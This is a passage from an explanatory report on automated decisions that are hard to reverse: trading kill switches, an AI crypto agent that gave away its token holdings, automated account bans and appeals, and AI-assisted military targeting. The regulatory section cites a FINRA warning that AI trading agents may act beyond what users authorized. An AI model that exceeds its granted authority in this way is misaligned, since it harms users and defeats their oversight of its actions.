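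The rule is narrow because cancelling a trade can hurt the other side. Someone who sold shares to Knight at a fair price may have already spent the money on other shares. If the exchange voids the sale, they still own the new shares but no longer have the money for them. Clear rules at least let traders know which trades will stand. CMS's *SEC* (2012) quotes Mary Schapiro, then head of the SEC, as saying that these rules and the new circuit breakers had helped to limit the impact of the fault at Knight.

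### Why a kill switch is blunt

A kill switch stops more than the faulty order. According to Cboe's *Risk Controls Summary*, the switch on its futures exchange cancels all open orders under a firm's identifier, across all products, and rejects new ones. It therefore also stops sound strategies that share the identifier.

The switch also leaves the firm with the positions it has already built up. If Knight had used one after 45 minutes, it would still have had billions of dollars in unwanted positions. Stopping halfway through two trades that are meant to balance can even create a position. Suppose a firm buys $100 million of shares from a client and starts selling futures to protect itself against a fall in price. If someone uses the switch when the firm has sold $40 million of futures, the other $60 million of shares is unprotected, and a 2% fall would cost the firm $1.2 million on that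 portion.

Citigroup had a similar problem in 2018 with an exchange's limit on order size. The bank was supposed to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares for a client at the closing price, but the exchange rejected both orders as too large. Staff noticed the rejected purchase and resubmitted part of it, but they didn't see the rejected sale until the auction had closed. Citigroup therefore bought 2 million shares with no matching sale. This pushed up the price, and the bank lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning.

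Some kill switches still allow orders that reduce risk. This makes them less blunt, but someone has to know which orders those are. At Knight, staff couldn't quickly tell where the growing position had come from, because the account mixed several kinds of trade.

FIA calls the kill switch a last resort and says that good pre-trade controls may make it redundant. The threshold formula supports this, but only if the other controls work. Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute during its fault. At that rate, a firm that would lose $1 million from a needless stop should stop trading at once, rather than investigate for another minute, if the chance of a fault is above 1/11, or about 9%. If other limits cap the loss at $100,000 a minute, the threshold rises to about 91%. A firm with loose limits therefore has to use the kill switch, its bluntest control, on weak evidence.

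### The case for automated trading

Automation failures don't imply that firms should return to manual trading. In its order against Knight, the SEC accepts that automation makes trading faster and lowers some costs for investors. In its notice against Citigroup, the FCA calls the benefits significant. Both regulators were penalizing a firm for an automation failure, so they had little reason to exaggerate the benefits, but neither measured them.

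Citigroup's two accidents show how automation can help by trading gradually. In 2018, staff sent a large order into a single auction with no limit on the price, and the price jumped. The algorithm in the 2022 incident was designed to avoid this by spreading an order over the day. When the trader cancelled, it had sold less than 1% of the $189 billion it had accepted. On an ordinary day, the same gradual selling should get a client a better price than one large sale. Automation also lets market makers, firms that stand ready to both buy and sell, quote prices in many products at once, which makes it easier for others to trade.

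These examples show how the benefit arises, but not how large it is or whether it outweighs rare disasters. A well-chosen limit seldom affects normal business. For example, a $4 billion limit on a basket doesn't block a $58 million sale, so firms can reduce the danger while keeping most of the benefit.

### AI agents with crypto wallets

No exchange can void a mistaken blockchain transfer. Once the network confirms it, the sender can only ask the recipient to return the money.

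In February 2026, an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde gave away cryptocurrency this way. *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, a post by its builder, Nik Pash (writing as pashpashpash), explains the cause. Pash had given the agent a wallet with $50,000, a social media account and the ability to trade. A stranger then created a token in the agent's name and gave the agent 5% of the supply. The agent regularly bought a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and sent it to people who asked for money.

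After a software error, Pash had to start a new session, and the agent lost its working memory. It relearned its habit from the old conversations but did not learn that it already owned a large number of tokens. When someone asked for about $320, supposedly for medical treatment, the agent bought about $300 worth of tokens. It checked its balance only after the purchase, saw 52 million tokens, assumed it had just bought them all, and sent everything.

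Pash put the loss at about $450,000, and the OECD incident entry *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) put it at $441,000. Both figures are market values, and selling 5% of a token's supply at once would probably have raised less. Pash reports that the publicity generated trading fees that brought the wallet to more than $300,000 by the end of the day, which offset some of the loss but didn't reverse the transfer.

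The agent made nearly the same mistake as the Citigroup trader. Both checked a single number that happened to look right, then acted on an amount that was far too large, by a factor of thousands for the trader and about 1,500 for the agent. Citigroup's limits and the slow algorithm kept more than 99% of the mistaken order from trading, but nothing prevented the agent from acting on its whole holding of the token.

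A limit of $500 per transfer would have stopped this mistake without stopping the gifts. The operator could also have kept most of the agent's tokens in a second wallet that the agent had no authority to use. Neither safeguard would have required the agent to remember what it owned. Because nobody can reverse the transfer, nearly all the operator's protection has to come from limits that apply beforehand.

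### What regulators say about AI trading agents

American regulators have so far mostly described the risks. FINRA warns in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* (January 2026) that agents may act without human approval or beyond what the user meant to authorize, and that their multi-step reasoning can be hard to trace. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (July 2026) reported that lawmakers were questioning the SEC about investor protection after the brokerage app Robinhood introduced AI trading tools.

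Existing rules cover part of the problem. Rule 15c3-5 applies to every order a broker sends to an exchange, so an order from an AI agent has to pass the same checks on price and size. FIA also says its recommended controls apply to AI. But an agent's order for a stock its user never wanted can pass every check if the price is normal and the amount is modest.

The Bank of England is more concerned about many agents acting alike. PYMNTS's *Bank of England Warns of Higher Market Volatility From AI-Driven Trading* summarizes a policy paper in which the Bank warned that firms using similar models and data may take similar positions and make a sell-off worse. The Bank also said that AI could reduce herding through better risk management and more personalized strategies. Insurance Journal reported in April 2026 that the Bank was using simulations to study AI's effects on the financial system, and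 that tests of trading agents would focus on herding.

Herding is coarse in the same way as Knight's orders, but across many firms. If 100 firms each sell $50 million of shares within their own limits, the market has to absorb $5 billion, and no single broker's checks will detect the total.

In a June 2026 speech, *Agents of change*, the Bank's deputy governor Sarah Breeden said that the rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that having a person involved in every agent action is unlikely to be realistic (Seers, 2026). The Bank had previously insisted that existing rules were enough. It is now considering new guardrails, including circuit breakers or kill switches that could limit or stop trading across a whole market.

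A market-wide switch could stop a sell-off that no single firm's limits would catch. It would also halt sound trading and prevent firms from selling positions they urgently need to close. The Bank would therefore face the kill-switch problem on a much larger scale, and would have to decide how sure it must be that agents are at fault before it stops everyone.

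## Automated account bans

A trading fault mainly costs money, but a person whose account is closed can lose years of messages and photographs, a business's customers and the means of signing in to other services, because all of these may depend on one login.

### From one post to a whole account

According to Meta's *Transparency Report for Instagram* (2025), software first estimates how likely it is that a post, comment or account breaks a rule, then either acts by itself or passes the case to a person. Meta also catches bots by limiting how fast an account can act, and it matches new material against known violations.

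A judgment about one post can close an account in two ways. For many violations, Meta gives the account a strike, which expires after a year, and it closes accounts that collect too many strikes. For the most serious violations, such as posting child sexual exploitation, Meta closes the account after one post, which the Oversight Board calls "one and done". The whole account stays closed while the holder appeals.

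A rule that bans an account after one violation is riskiest for people who post a lot. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless post in 100,000, someone who has posted 1,000 times has about a 1% chance of at least one wrong flag. If a ban requires two flags and the errors are independent, the chance of a wrongful ban falls to about 1 in 20,000.

One person's posts are often alike, though. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes a Czech photographer of artistic nudes whose picture Facebook removed, although the photographer had blurred it as Meta's rules require. A classifier that wrongly flags one such picture may wrongly flag the next, so a second flag adds little evidence of a violation.

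### Why rare violations lead to wrongful bans

Suppose a platform has 1 million accounts, of which 1,000 break the rules. Its detector catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, so it classifies 99.9% of all accounts correctly. But it flags 950 accounts that break the rules and 999 that don't, so if the platform bans every flagged account, more than half the bans are wrong.

The result depends heavily on how common violations are. The table uses the same detector throughout.

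| Accounts breaking the rules | Guilty accounts flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | Share of bans that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 950 | 999 | 51% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 990 | 9% |
| 100,000 | 95,000 | 900 | 0.9% |

A detector that works well in a sweep of fake accounts may therefore be unfit for a rare offence. In the earlier scammer example, a platform that counted the holder's losses needed to be about 95% confident before closing the account. With 1,000 guilty accounts in a million, the detector would have to wrongly flag no more than about 1 in 21,000 innocent accounts to reach that level.

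A second check helps because it covers far fewer accounts. Suppose a person reviews the 1,949 flagged accounts, confirms 95% of the guilty ones and clears 90% of the innocent ones. About one ban in ten would then be wrong, which is much better but still short of the required confidence.

Similarly, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*, about one in ten of its content removals was a mistake, but these mistakes were less than one in 1,000 of all the content people produced. The first figure is the one to compare with a threshold, because it is the error rate among the actions taken.

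### Appeals and reversals

The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to publish figures on account closures and appeals. Between January and June 2025, Meta closed 43.7 million Instagram accounts in the EU, 92% of them automatically. Most closures came under its "Account Integrity" policy, which covers accounts that Meta considers harmful to the community.

| Reason for closure | Closures | Appeals | Accounts restored | Restored, as a share of appeals | Restored, as a share of closures |
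|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account integrity | 37.2 million | 8.5 million | 2.9 million | 34% | 8% |
| Fraud and deception | 171,000 | 89,000 | 45,000 | 50% | 26% |
| All other reasons | 6.4 million | 3.3 million | 1.7 million | 51% | 26% |
| Total | 43.7 million | 11.9 million | 4.6 million | 39% | 11% |

The shares are approximate, because some appeals and restorations concern earlier closures. They also aren't exact error rates because, according to Meta, some restorations don't correct an error and some errors never lead to a restoration. Still, 4.6 million restored accounts in six months is a lot when the penalty cuts people off completely while they wait.

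Meta's own indicator of accuracy, the share of all automated actions on Facebook and Instagram that it later reversed, is much lower at 4.1%. That figure mixes account closures with many milder actions. For Instagram posts, the reversal rate varied from 6.1% in Spanish to 22.1% in Danish. Differences in how often people appeal could explain part of that gap. But if the classifier is less accurate in Danish, using one threshold for all languages would wrongly remove a larger share of Danish posts.

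Reversal rates also differ widely between companies. In the second half of 2025, TikTok reversed 46.2% of the decisions that users complained about and YouTube reversed 9.6%, according to the platform reports compiled in Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*. These rates cover complaints of every kind. The European Commission puts the average since the law took effect at 30% of 165 million appealed decisions.

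An accurate classifier can still have a high reversal rate on appeal. Global Dating Insights reports that later checks confirmed 97.6% of TikTok's automated decisions. At that rate, if TikTok removed 1 million videos, 24,000 of the removals would be wrong. If half of the wrongly treated users appealed but only 1.4% of the others did, about 47% of the appeals should succeed. Appeal figures therefore can't replace checks on a random sample of account closures, which would also include people who never appealed.

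Users in the EU can also take a dispute to an outside body, such as Appeals Centre Europe. It began accepting disputes about account suspensions in June 2025 and had received more than 14,000 by March 2026. Over 5,000 were within its remit, but platforms supplied the content it needed in fewer than 150. It overturned 35% of those suspensions. According to MyJoyOnline, Meta provided the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 cases.

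When a platform sends nothing, Appeals Centre Europe rules for the user by default, which makes platforms look worse than the evidence shows. Maynard found that 85.5% of decided out-of-court disputes in the second half of 2025 went against the platform, and suggests this may be because stronger cases reach this stage. Default rulings probably explain much of it. They made up 72% of Appeals Centre Europe's decisions over its year. Where it saw the content, it overturned 59% of platforms' decisions of all kinds.

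Winning by default may not help the user either, because the decisions aren't binding and platforms don't consistently report whether they comply. Decisions take 65 days on average, so even a user who gets the account back has often lost two months of contact and income.

### Google Cloud's suspension of Railway

On 19 May 2026, less than a month after the PocketOS deletion, Google Cloud automatically suspended the production account of Railway, the hosting company in that case, along with many other accounts. *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026) gives Railway's timeline.

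| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:20 | Google Cloud suspends the account |
| 22:22 | Railway files an urgent ticket |
| 22:29 | Railway regains access, but its machines there have stopped and it can't reach their disks |
| 22:35 | Services hosted outside Google Cloud start to become unreachable |
| 23:54 | All disks are ready again |
| 01:38 | The network works again |
| 02:47 | GitHub starts limiting Railway's requests, which stops some users from logging in |
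| 04:00 | The dashboard and API work again |
| 06:14 | Railway ends active recovery and starts monitoring |

Some of these times don't quite fit together, since Railway's monitoring detected failures at 22:10, before the stated time of the suspension.

Google Cloud reversed its decision within seven minutes of the ticket, but the outage lasted about eight hours. Restoring access to the account didn't restart anything, so staff had to recover disks, machines and networking separately. When they did, a large number of repeated requests triggered GitHub's limit.

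The outage also affected services on computers that Google didn't control. Railway ran some customers' services on its own hardware and on Amazon's cloud, and these kept running. But the system that supplied the routes for incoming traffic was in Google Cloud. Saved copies of the routes worked for a while, but once they expired, nobody could reach the services.

Some effects outlasted the outage. InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* reports that customers couldn't reach their database backups during the incident, and quotes one who had made an emergency move to Microsoft's cloud. The suspension wasn't fully reversible, because it had done harm before Google could lift it.

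This is mostly Railway's account, and Railway had an interest in blaming Google, although it took full responsibility for depending on a single supplier. InfoQ found no public statement from Google explaining the suspension, and Google had not replied to The Stack's request for comment before The Stack published its article. The closest thing to Google's side is TechRadar's *We are livid and still trying to get all the details* (2026), which reports, without naming a source, that Google Cloud had detected a surge of abuse, particularly cryptocurrency mining, across many accounts and had warned the affected users. Railway says Google contacted no individual customers beforehand. Google Cloud promises in its documentation to notify customers about abuse and to try not to disrupt critical work.

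If Google was trying to stop mining, one rule for every account was a poor fit. Suppose that waiting an hour to contact the customer lets a miner use $1,000 of computing. If a wrongful suspension would do $100 of harm to a hobbyist, the formula for waiting justifies suspending immediately at about 9% confidence. If it would do $1 million of harm to a hosting company and its customers, the required confidence is 99.9%. Google could have estimated the difference in harm from the size of the account, since Railway says it spends about $2 million a month with Google.

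Railway also had an account manager it could contact directly. agwa describes another customer, SSLMate, which appealed against a suspension on a Friday. That Sunday, SSLMate received an automated email saying it had lost all access. Google restored most of SSLMate's projects on Monday without explanation, shortly after the blog post about the case reached the front page of Hacker News, a popular technology forum. The timing doesn't prove that publicity helped, but most customers couldn't rely on an appeal that works only with publicity.

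### The Oversight Board's ruling

Personal contacts at Meta also decided the case behind the Oversight Board's ruling of 4 June 2026, this time in the victim's favor. An Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers had posted two images of a journalist with a bullseye over her face, and Meta's systems didn't act on them. The journalist complained to people she knew at the company. After a first review, Meta removed only a sexual insult. A second review found the threats, and Meta permanently closed the account in 2025.

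Meta's internal experts made that decision, so the case provides little evidence of how accurate automated bans are. It does show the harm of acting too late. Two posts that were enough on their own to justify closing the account stayed up while the account was just short of the number of strikes that would have closed it automatically.

The Board upheld the ban because it judged the threats credible and severe, and found nothing in the posts that made them political rhetoric or news. The account's many earlier strikes supported its conclusion that no milder measure would keep the journalist safe, but they wouldn't have been enough on their own to decide the case. The Board heard from the journalist but not from the account holder, because Meta itself had referred the case.

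The Board criticised Meta's treatment of both people on due process grounds. The delay left the journalist in danger and gave the account holder fewer chances to understand the rules and change his behaviour. Two pages of Meta's published rules also contradicted each other on whether a 30-day restriction on creating content could follow five strikes or ten. For bans after a single violation, Meta's reviewers considered factors such as "user behavior and recent activity", which the Board found so broad that two reviewers could reach different results on the same facts.

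The Board's clearest advice on appeals is that a platform shouldn't rerun a decision through the same automated process and expect a different result. Users should be able to explain in writing why the decision is wrong, and to see the reasons for it even after losing the account. The Board wants platforms to prioritize human review of borderline cases, especially under a one-violation rule. It accepts that better AI can make reviews more accurate.

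The Board's advice fits the base-rate example. If the first detector wrongly flags 999 accounts because of patterns in their data, running it again will flag the same 999. A reviewer who reads the account holder's explanation has information the detector did not. But the ruling was a pilot, so the Board issued these points as principles for the industry rather than formal recommendations to Meta.

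### Graduated penalties

Platforms have milder options than a permanent ban, each of which leaves the holder with something.

| Penalty | What the holder keeps | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Everything | Someone who means to do harm can ignore it |
| Reduced reach | The account and its posts, with a smaller audience | It doesn't stop private messages |
| Loss of one feature | Every other feature | The holder can break the rules in another way |
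| Temporary lock | The account, once the lock ends | The harm can resume afterwards |
| Ban with data export | A copy of messages and photographs | The holder still loses followers and income |

A temporary lock can make a weak judgment useful. In the scammer example, closing a scammer's account gained 50 units and closing an honest user's account lost 1,005. At those values, closing all 1,949 flagged accounts would do about 956,000 units of net harm. Suppose the platform instead locks each account for two days while a person checks it, which gains 45 units if the holder is a scammer and loses 5 if not. Locking all of them would gain about 38,000 units, and the platform would need only 10% confidence that a holder is a scammer to justify a lock.

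The case of the banned Instagram account doesn't settle whether milder penalties change people's behaviour. Meta had restricted the account ten times, seven of them for 30 days, without ending the violations. But these restrictions only stopped the holder from broadcasting live, while the violations were in ordinary posts. The Board doubted that such a penalty could work and suggested making accounts read-only for a set period instead. It expected this to influence behaviour more, but offered no measurements.

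Meta's complaint figures are a rough guide to how much milder actions burden users. On Instagram in the EU, Meta reduced the reach of 1.8 million posts for nudity or sexual activity in the first half of 2025 and received 489 complaints. It removed 1.7 million posts under its nudity policy and received about 364,000 complaints. Reduced reach probably does less harm than removal, but it is also harder to notice, and users who don't notice it can't appeal.

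Meta can also close part of an account, such as its advertising, and leave the rest working. It did this 2.3 million times on Facebook and Instagram together in the same period, compared with 43.7 million full closures on Instagram alone. Users appealed about 97,000 of the partial closures and won about two-thirds of those appeals. Meta's decisions to impose this narrower penalty were not obviously more accurate than its decisions to close whole accounts.

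None of these figures measures whether a penalty prevents the next violation. A platform could test this by randomly assigning borderline accounts to either a week in read-only mode or the existing penalty, then comparing how often each group breaks the rules again. The test should also measure harm to other users and exclude cases involving threats or child abuse, where a weaker response could endanger someone.

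### The case for immediate, complete removal

The argument for closing accounts at once is strong in cases of fraud and child abuse. A scammer who gets a warning can take more money before the second strike. An abuser contacting children can do grave harm in a day, and a warning may prompt them to destroy evidence or move to another account. Partial restrictions can also leave open the route the offender uses next.

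The number of accounts is another reason to automate bans. Meta closed about 240,000 Instagram accounts a day in the EU, and many harmful accounts would stay open longer if a person had to approve each closure.

These arguments support acting quickly, but they don't show that the first action has to be permanent. A platform can lock an account at once, stop its messages and payments, preserve the evidence and have a person decide whether to close it for good. While the lock lasts, it protects victims as well as a ban would, so waiting to close the account permanently does very little harm. If a wrongful closure does 1,005 units of harm and the delay does 1, closing the account immediately requires 99.9% confidence under the formula for waiting.

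The risk of error is also serious in these categories. Half of the appeals against fraud closures on Instagram succeeded. Meta restored 46% of the posts that users appealed in the category of child sexual exploitation, abuse and nudity, although this figure covers posts rather than accounts. In unverified public comments to the Oversight Board, many people said Meta had banned them for child exploitation when they had posted nothing of the kind. Such an accusation can do lasting damage by itself, and people who face it can't turn to Appeals Centre Europe, which doesn't take cases about child sexual abuse material.

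Having people review appeals would be expensive but possible. At five minutes each, the 11.9 million Instagram appeals would take about 950 full-time reviewers. Meta has around 40,000 people working on safety and security worldwide, though they have other work and the EU is only one of its markets. Meta could start with appeals against bans that followed a single violation, where the account holder had no earlier warning.

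A lock can also do serious harm, as it did to Railway's customers within minutes. If it lasts 65 days, the average length of an outside appeal, it may be no better than a ban for a business. The platform therefore has to set a deadline for the review and restrict only what the suspected abuse requires. For example, a cloud provider that suspects cryptocurrency mining could stop the suspicious machines and leave the rest of the account running.

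## Weapons

A military can call off a strike only before it lands, so every check that protects civilians has to work before then, whereas a platform can still restore a wrongly banned account, even if the holder has lost customers in the meantime.

### From a sensor or database to a strike

A planned strike usually starts from a database of known sites, such as bases and missile stores. A strike on a moving or newly found target starts from a sensor, such as a drone's camera. In both cases, analysts have to work out what the target is and whether it is lawful to attack. Planners choose a munition and estimate how many civilians it would harm. A commander then approves the strike, often with a lawyer's advice, and a crew carries it out.

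Software can speed up every step before a launch. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that the Pentagon used Palantir's targeting program, the Maven Smart System, to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Maven condenses hours or days of planning into minutes, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

A system can get one step right and still contribute to a wrong strike. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes an American raid in the Syrian village of Barisha in 2019. Image-recognition software from Project Maven, the Pentagon program behind the later system, spotted a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and blew off a third man's arm. The survivor said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his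 claim and never released the results of a second review. If he is right, the attack hit civilians. The software had correctly detected a vehicle, but the detection did not show who was in it.

Air Force Times cites Pentagon data published in 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%. Those figures are old for this field, and they don't show how often the software mistook a civilian object for a military one. In a 2021 US Air Force test, which is more relevant to thresholds, a targeting program reported about 90% confidence but was right only about 25% of the time. An operator who trusted the reported confidence would have accepted about three wrong identifications for every right one.

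### Precise identification and narrow effects

"Precision" can mean how well a system tells targets apart or how narrowly a munition confines its effects. A confidence score about one person covers only identification, not who else is in the building.

Suppose a system is 90% sure that a man in an apartment building is a militant. One available bomb would kill him and the 15 civilians around him, while a smaller munition would kill him and only three of the civilians. The table shows the average number of civilians killed per strike, counting the man as a civilian if the system is wrong.

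| Confidence that the man is a militant | Large bomb | Smaller munition |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 15.1 | 3.1 |
| 100% | 15 | 3 |

Perfect identification saves an average of 0.1 civilians per strike, and the smaller munition saves 12. Identification matters more when the munition affects a smaller area, and it would determine the whole result if the munition killed only the person targeted.

A strike on a suspected militant's home kills him only if he is there. If the system is 90% sure that he is a militant and 80% sure that he is at home, and the two are independent, the chance that the strike kills a militant is only 72%, but his neighbours would die whether or not it does.

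In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul hit the intended car but killed 10 civilians, seven of them children, because the military had misidentified the people it was following. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) counts this among several preventable errors. In July 2022, another American drone strike in Kabul killed the al-Qaeda leader Ayman al-Zawahiri on a balcony, reportedly with a missile that carries blades instead of explosives. American officials said it harmed nobody else. Both munitions were small by military standards, but the military had identified its target correctly only in the second strike.

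### The Patriot shootdowns in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. A Patriot missile does little damage beyond the aircraft it hits, so the main error was misidentifying the aircraft.

On 23 March, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The UK Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the descending plane as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Its criteria for such missiles were very broad and not specific to the weapons Iraq had. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had probably failed. The battery also lacked its full communications equipment, so its crew had little information from other units.

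The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence. The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But if the object had been a missile, waiting could have killed them. Under the threshold formula, a dangerous delay justifies acting on lower confidence, so an air-defence crew needs most of its evidence before the alarm.

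On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed the pilot. The system had mistaken the aircraft for a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018) explains that the battery was in automatic firing mode. When an officer ordered the crew to make the launchers ready, the system fired without a separate human decision to shoot.

In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance. It found that the system was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach suits a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days the Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With about 60 batteries operating, the system had millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat. Two mistakes in two million observations would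 be an error rate of only one in a million. The board recommended more operator involvement and control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training.

### Lavender

In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine published an investigation by Yuval Abraham into an Israeli system called Lavender. Abraham's sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, said that Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and that at its peak the system had marked about 37,000 people as suspects.

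According to the officers, staff checked a sample of several hundred marked people and found that about 10% had been marked by mistake. The army then approved wide use of the lists. Officers typically spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a strike, mainly to check that the person was male. At that rate, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. If the 10% rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

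If the error rate across a list was 10%, the names near the cutoff were probably wrong more often than that. The officers said that commanders sometimes lowered the cutoff to get more targets, and the names this added would have been even less reliable.

The officers also described broad actions. Another program alerted the army when a marked person entered the family home, and the army often bombed the house at night. The army preferred unguided bombs for junior militants, to save more expensive guided ones. The officers said the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant in the first weeks of the war. Sometimes the target had left the house before the bomb fell, and nobody had checked again.

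The Israeli military denied the central claims. It said it doesn't use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It said analysts must independently check whether each target meets the legal requirements, and that commanders don't approve strikes if they expect excessive civilian harm. It also defended unguided bombs as standard weapons that pilots can drop accurately.

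Nobody outside the military has published the logs that could settle the dispute. The six officers gave detailed accounts from direct knowledge, but they may not have seen how every unit worked. The dispute is also partly about wording, because a database that ranks people by their links to known militants could fit both sides' descriptions. If the officers described the limits on civilian deaths accurately, the permitted breadth of the strikes endangered civilians far more than Lavender's errors did. At 15 civilian deaths for each correctly identified militant, removing every misidentified person from the list would have prevented only a small share of the deaths.

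### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the city of Minab. Iranian state media said 168 children and 14 adults died, according to CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence* (2026). Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) put the number of children killed at about 120.

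The public evidence points strongly to an American missile. The New York Times (2026) used satellite images and videos to show that a precision strike damaged the school at about the same time as attacks on the adjacent naval base. It also verified a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the base. CNN's sources said that within a week, the military's first damage reviews had indicated American responsibility. In July, though, the Associated Press (2026) reported that the Trump administration had not directly accepted blame.

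The school building was once part of the base, which Iran's Revolutionary Guards use. According to Just Security, the two were separated sometime between 2013 and 2016. The Washington Post (2026) found that separate entrances had appeared by early 2016 and that a play area was visible on Google Earth from 2017. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth alleged that Iran was launching attacks from schools, but experts told the newspaper that being next to a base, or even inside one, doesn't make a school a lawful target.

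Press reports attribute the strike at least partly to old intelligence. According to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarized by The Decoder, an analyst had noted in 2019 that the building was a school, but the note never reached the target database. Three sources told CNN that the targeting platform contained repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

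A program can match a missile's coordinates to a database entry perfectly and still send the missile to a school if the entry is ten years old. If 2% of buildings in military compounds changed use each year, an entry that nobody had checked for ten years would have about an 18% chance of being wrong. Confidence in a target should therefore fall as the evidence ages. When the entry is wrong, a more accurate missile is more likely to hit the wrong building.

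The role of AI is much less clear. Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Newsweek. Newsweek also cites reports that officials blamed over-reliance on AI. Neither point establishes that Maven selected the school, or that a slower process would have caught the mistake. Semafor's sources blamed people rather than AI, and officials told The New York Times that the cause was probably a common human error, not new technology.

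Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The head of its British business has argued that militaries decide how to use such tools, MyJoyOnline reported. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time of the strike. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, according to The Next Web. Palantir, Anthropic and the officials who approved the targets all have an interest in who is blamed.

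The military has completed an investigation but hasn't published its findings. Investigators sent them to US Central Command in April, and an official told CNN that the failures went back years and needed further examination. Stewart and Zengerle (2026) reported that a commander said in May that the investigation was nearly finished and called it "complex" because the school was on an active cruise missile base. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that Hegseth's advisers wanted to hold the report until after the elections on 3 November. Newsweek reported that the Pentagon still had not released it by 26 November.

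Old intelligence is therefore the best-supported part of the explanation. The public evidence doesn't settle whether AI selected the site, raised its priority, left people too little time to check it, or made no difference.

### What the law requires

The main rules on attacks are in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has signed but not ratified it, and Israel has not joined it. Both still accept distinction and proportionality as binding customary law. The Pentagon also has its own rules for weapons that use autonomy in Directive 3000.09, which it revised in January 2023.

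| Rule | What it requires | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction (Articles 48, 50 and 52) | Attack only military targets, and in case of doubt treat a person as a civilian and a school as civilian | Confidence |
| Verification (Article 57) | Do everything feasible to confirm that the target is military | Confidence |
| Choice of weapon (Article 57) | Take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, to minimize civilian harm | Breadth |
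| Proportionality (Articles 51 and 57) | Don't attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage | Breadth |
| Cancellation (Article 57) | Cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or the harm would be excessive | Chance to abort |
| Directive 3000.09 | Allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", test weapons realistically, limit engagements in time and area, and stop or ask an operator if a weapon can't stay within those limits | All three |

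None of these rules sets a numerical threshold. Distinction requires enough confidence to overcome doubt, but lawyers disagree about how much that is. Proportionality resembles the threshold formula because it weighs a loss against a gain, but the treaty gives no common scale for comparing civilian lives with military advantage. Proportionality still applies when a commander is certain about the target.

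The duty to cancel an attack depends on someone continuing to watch the target. In the 2021 Kabul strike, a later Air Force review found that surveillance video had shown a child in the area about two minutes before the launch, but the people watching missed it. An operator can sometimes steer a guided missile away after launch, but not an unguided bomb. Article 57 doesn't expressly require munitions that crews can divert, though its rule on the choice of weapon may favour them where they are available. In Minab, a divertible missile would have helped only if someone had realized in time that the building was a school.

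Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence in Minab showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. Public satellite images support that view, since a simple check of them could have revealed the playground. But the law generally judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time, so a reasonable mistake isn't necessarily a violation. Whether this one was reasonable depends on who saw the warnings and how much time they had, which the unpublished investigation presumably covers.

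Directive 3000.09 probably matters less to such cases than its subject suggests. It covers weapon systems, and its strictest reviews apply to weapons that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. If a person approves each target a program recommends, those reviews generally don't apply, even if the person spends only 20 seconds on each one. The directive also exempts some supervised defensive systems from senior review when they protect against attacks that leave little time to respond, as the Patriot does.

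### The case for precision

People make terrible targeting errors without AI. Crootof points to the 2015 American strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan, which killed at least 42 people, and to the 2021 Kabul strike. She blames the Pentagon rather than AI for such preventable mistakes. Because people perform poorly at targeting, a system could make many errors and still do better than they do.

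AI could also run checks that people skip. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts want software to compare target lists with public services such as Google Maps and flag conflicts for a person to review. That check might have caught the Minab error, and software could repeat it for thousands of entries every day. Software could also keep watching for children after a commander approves a strike.

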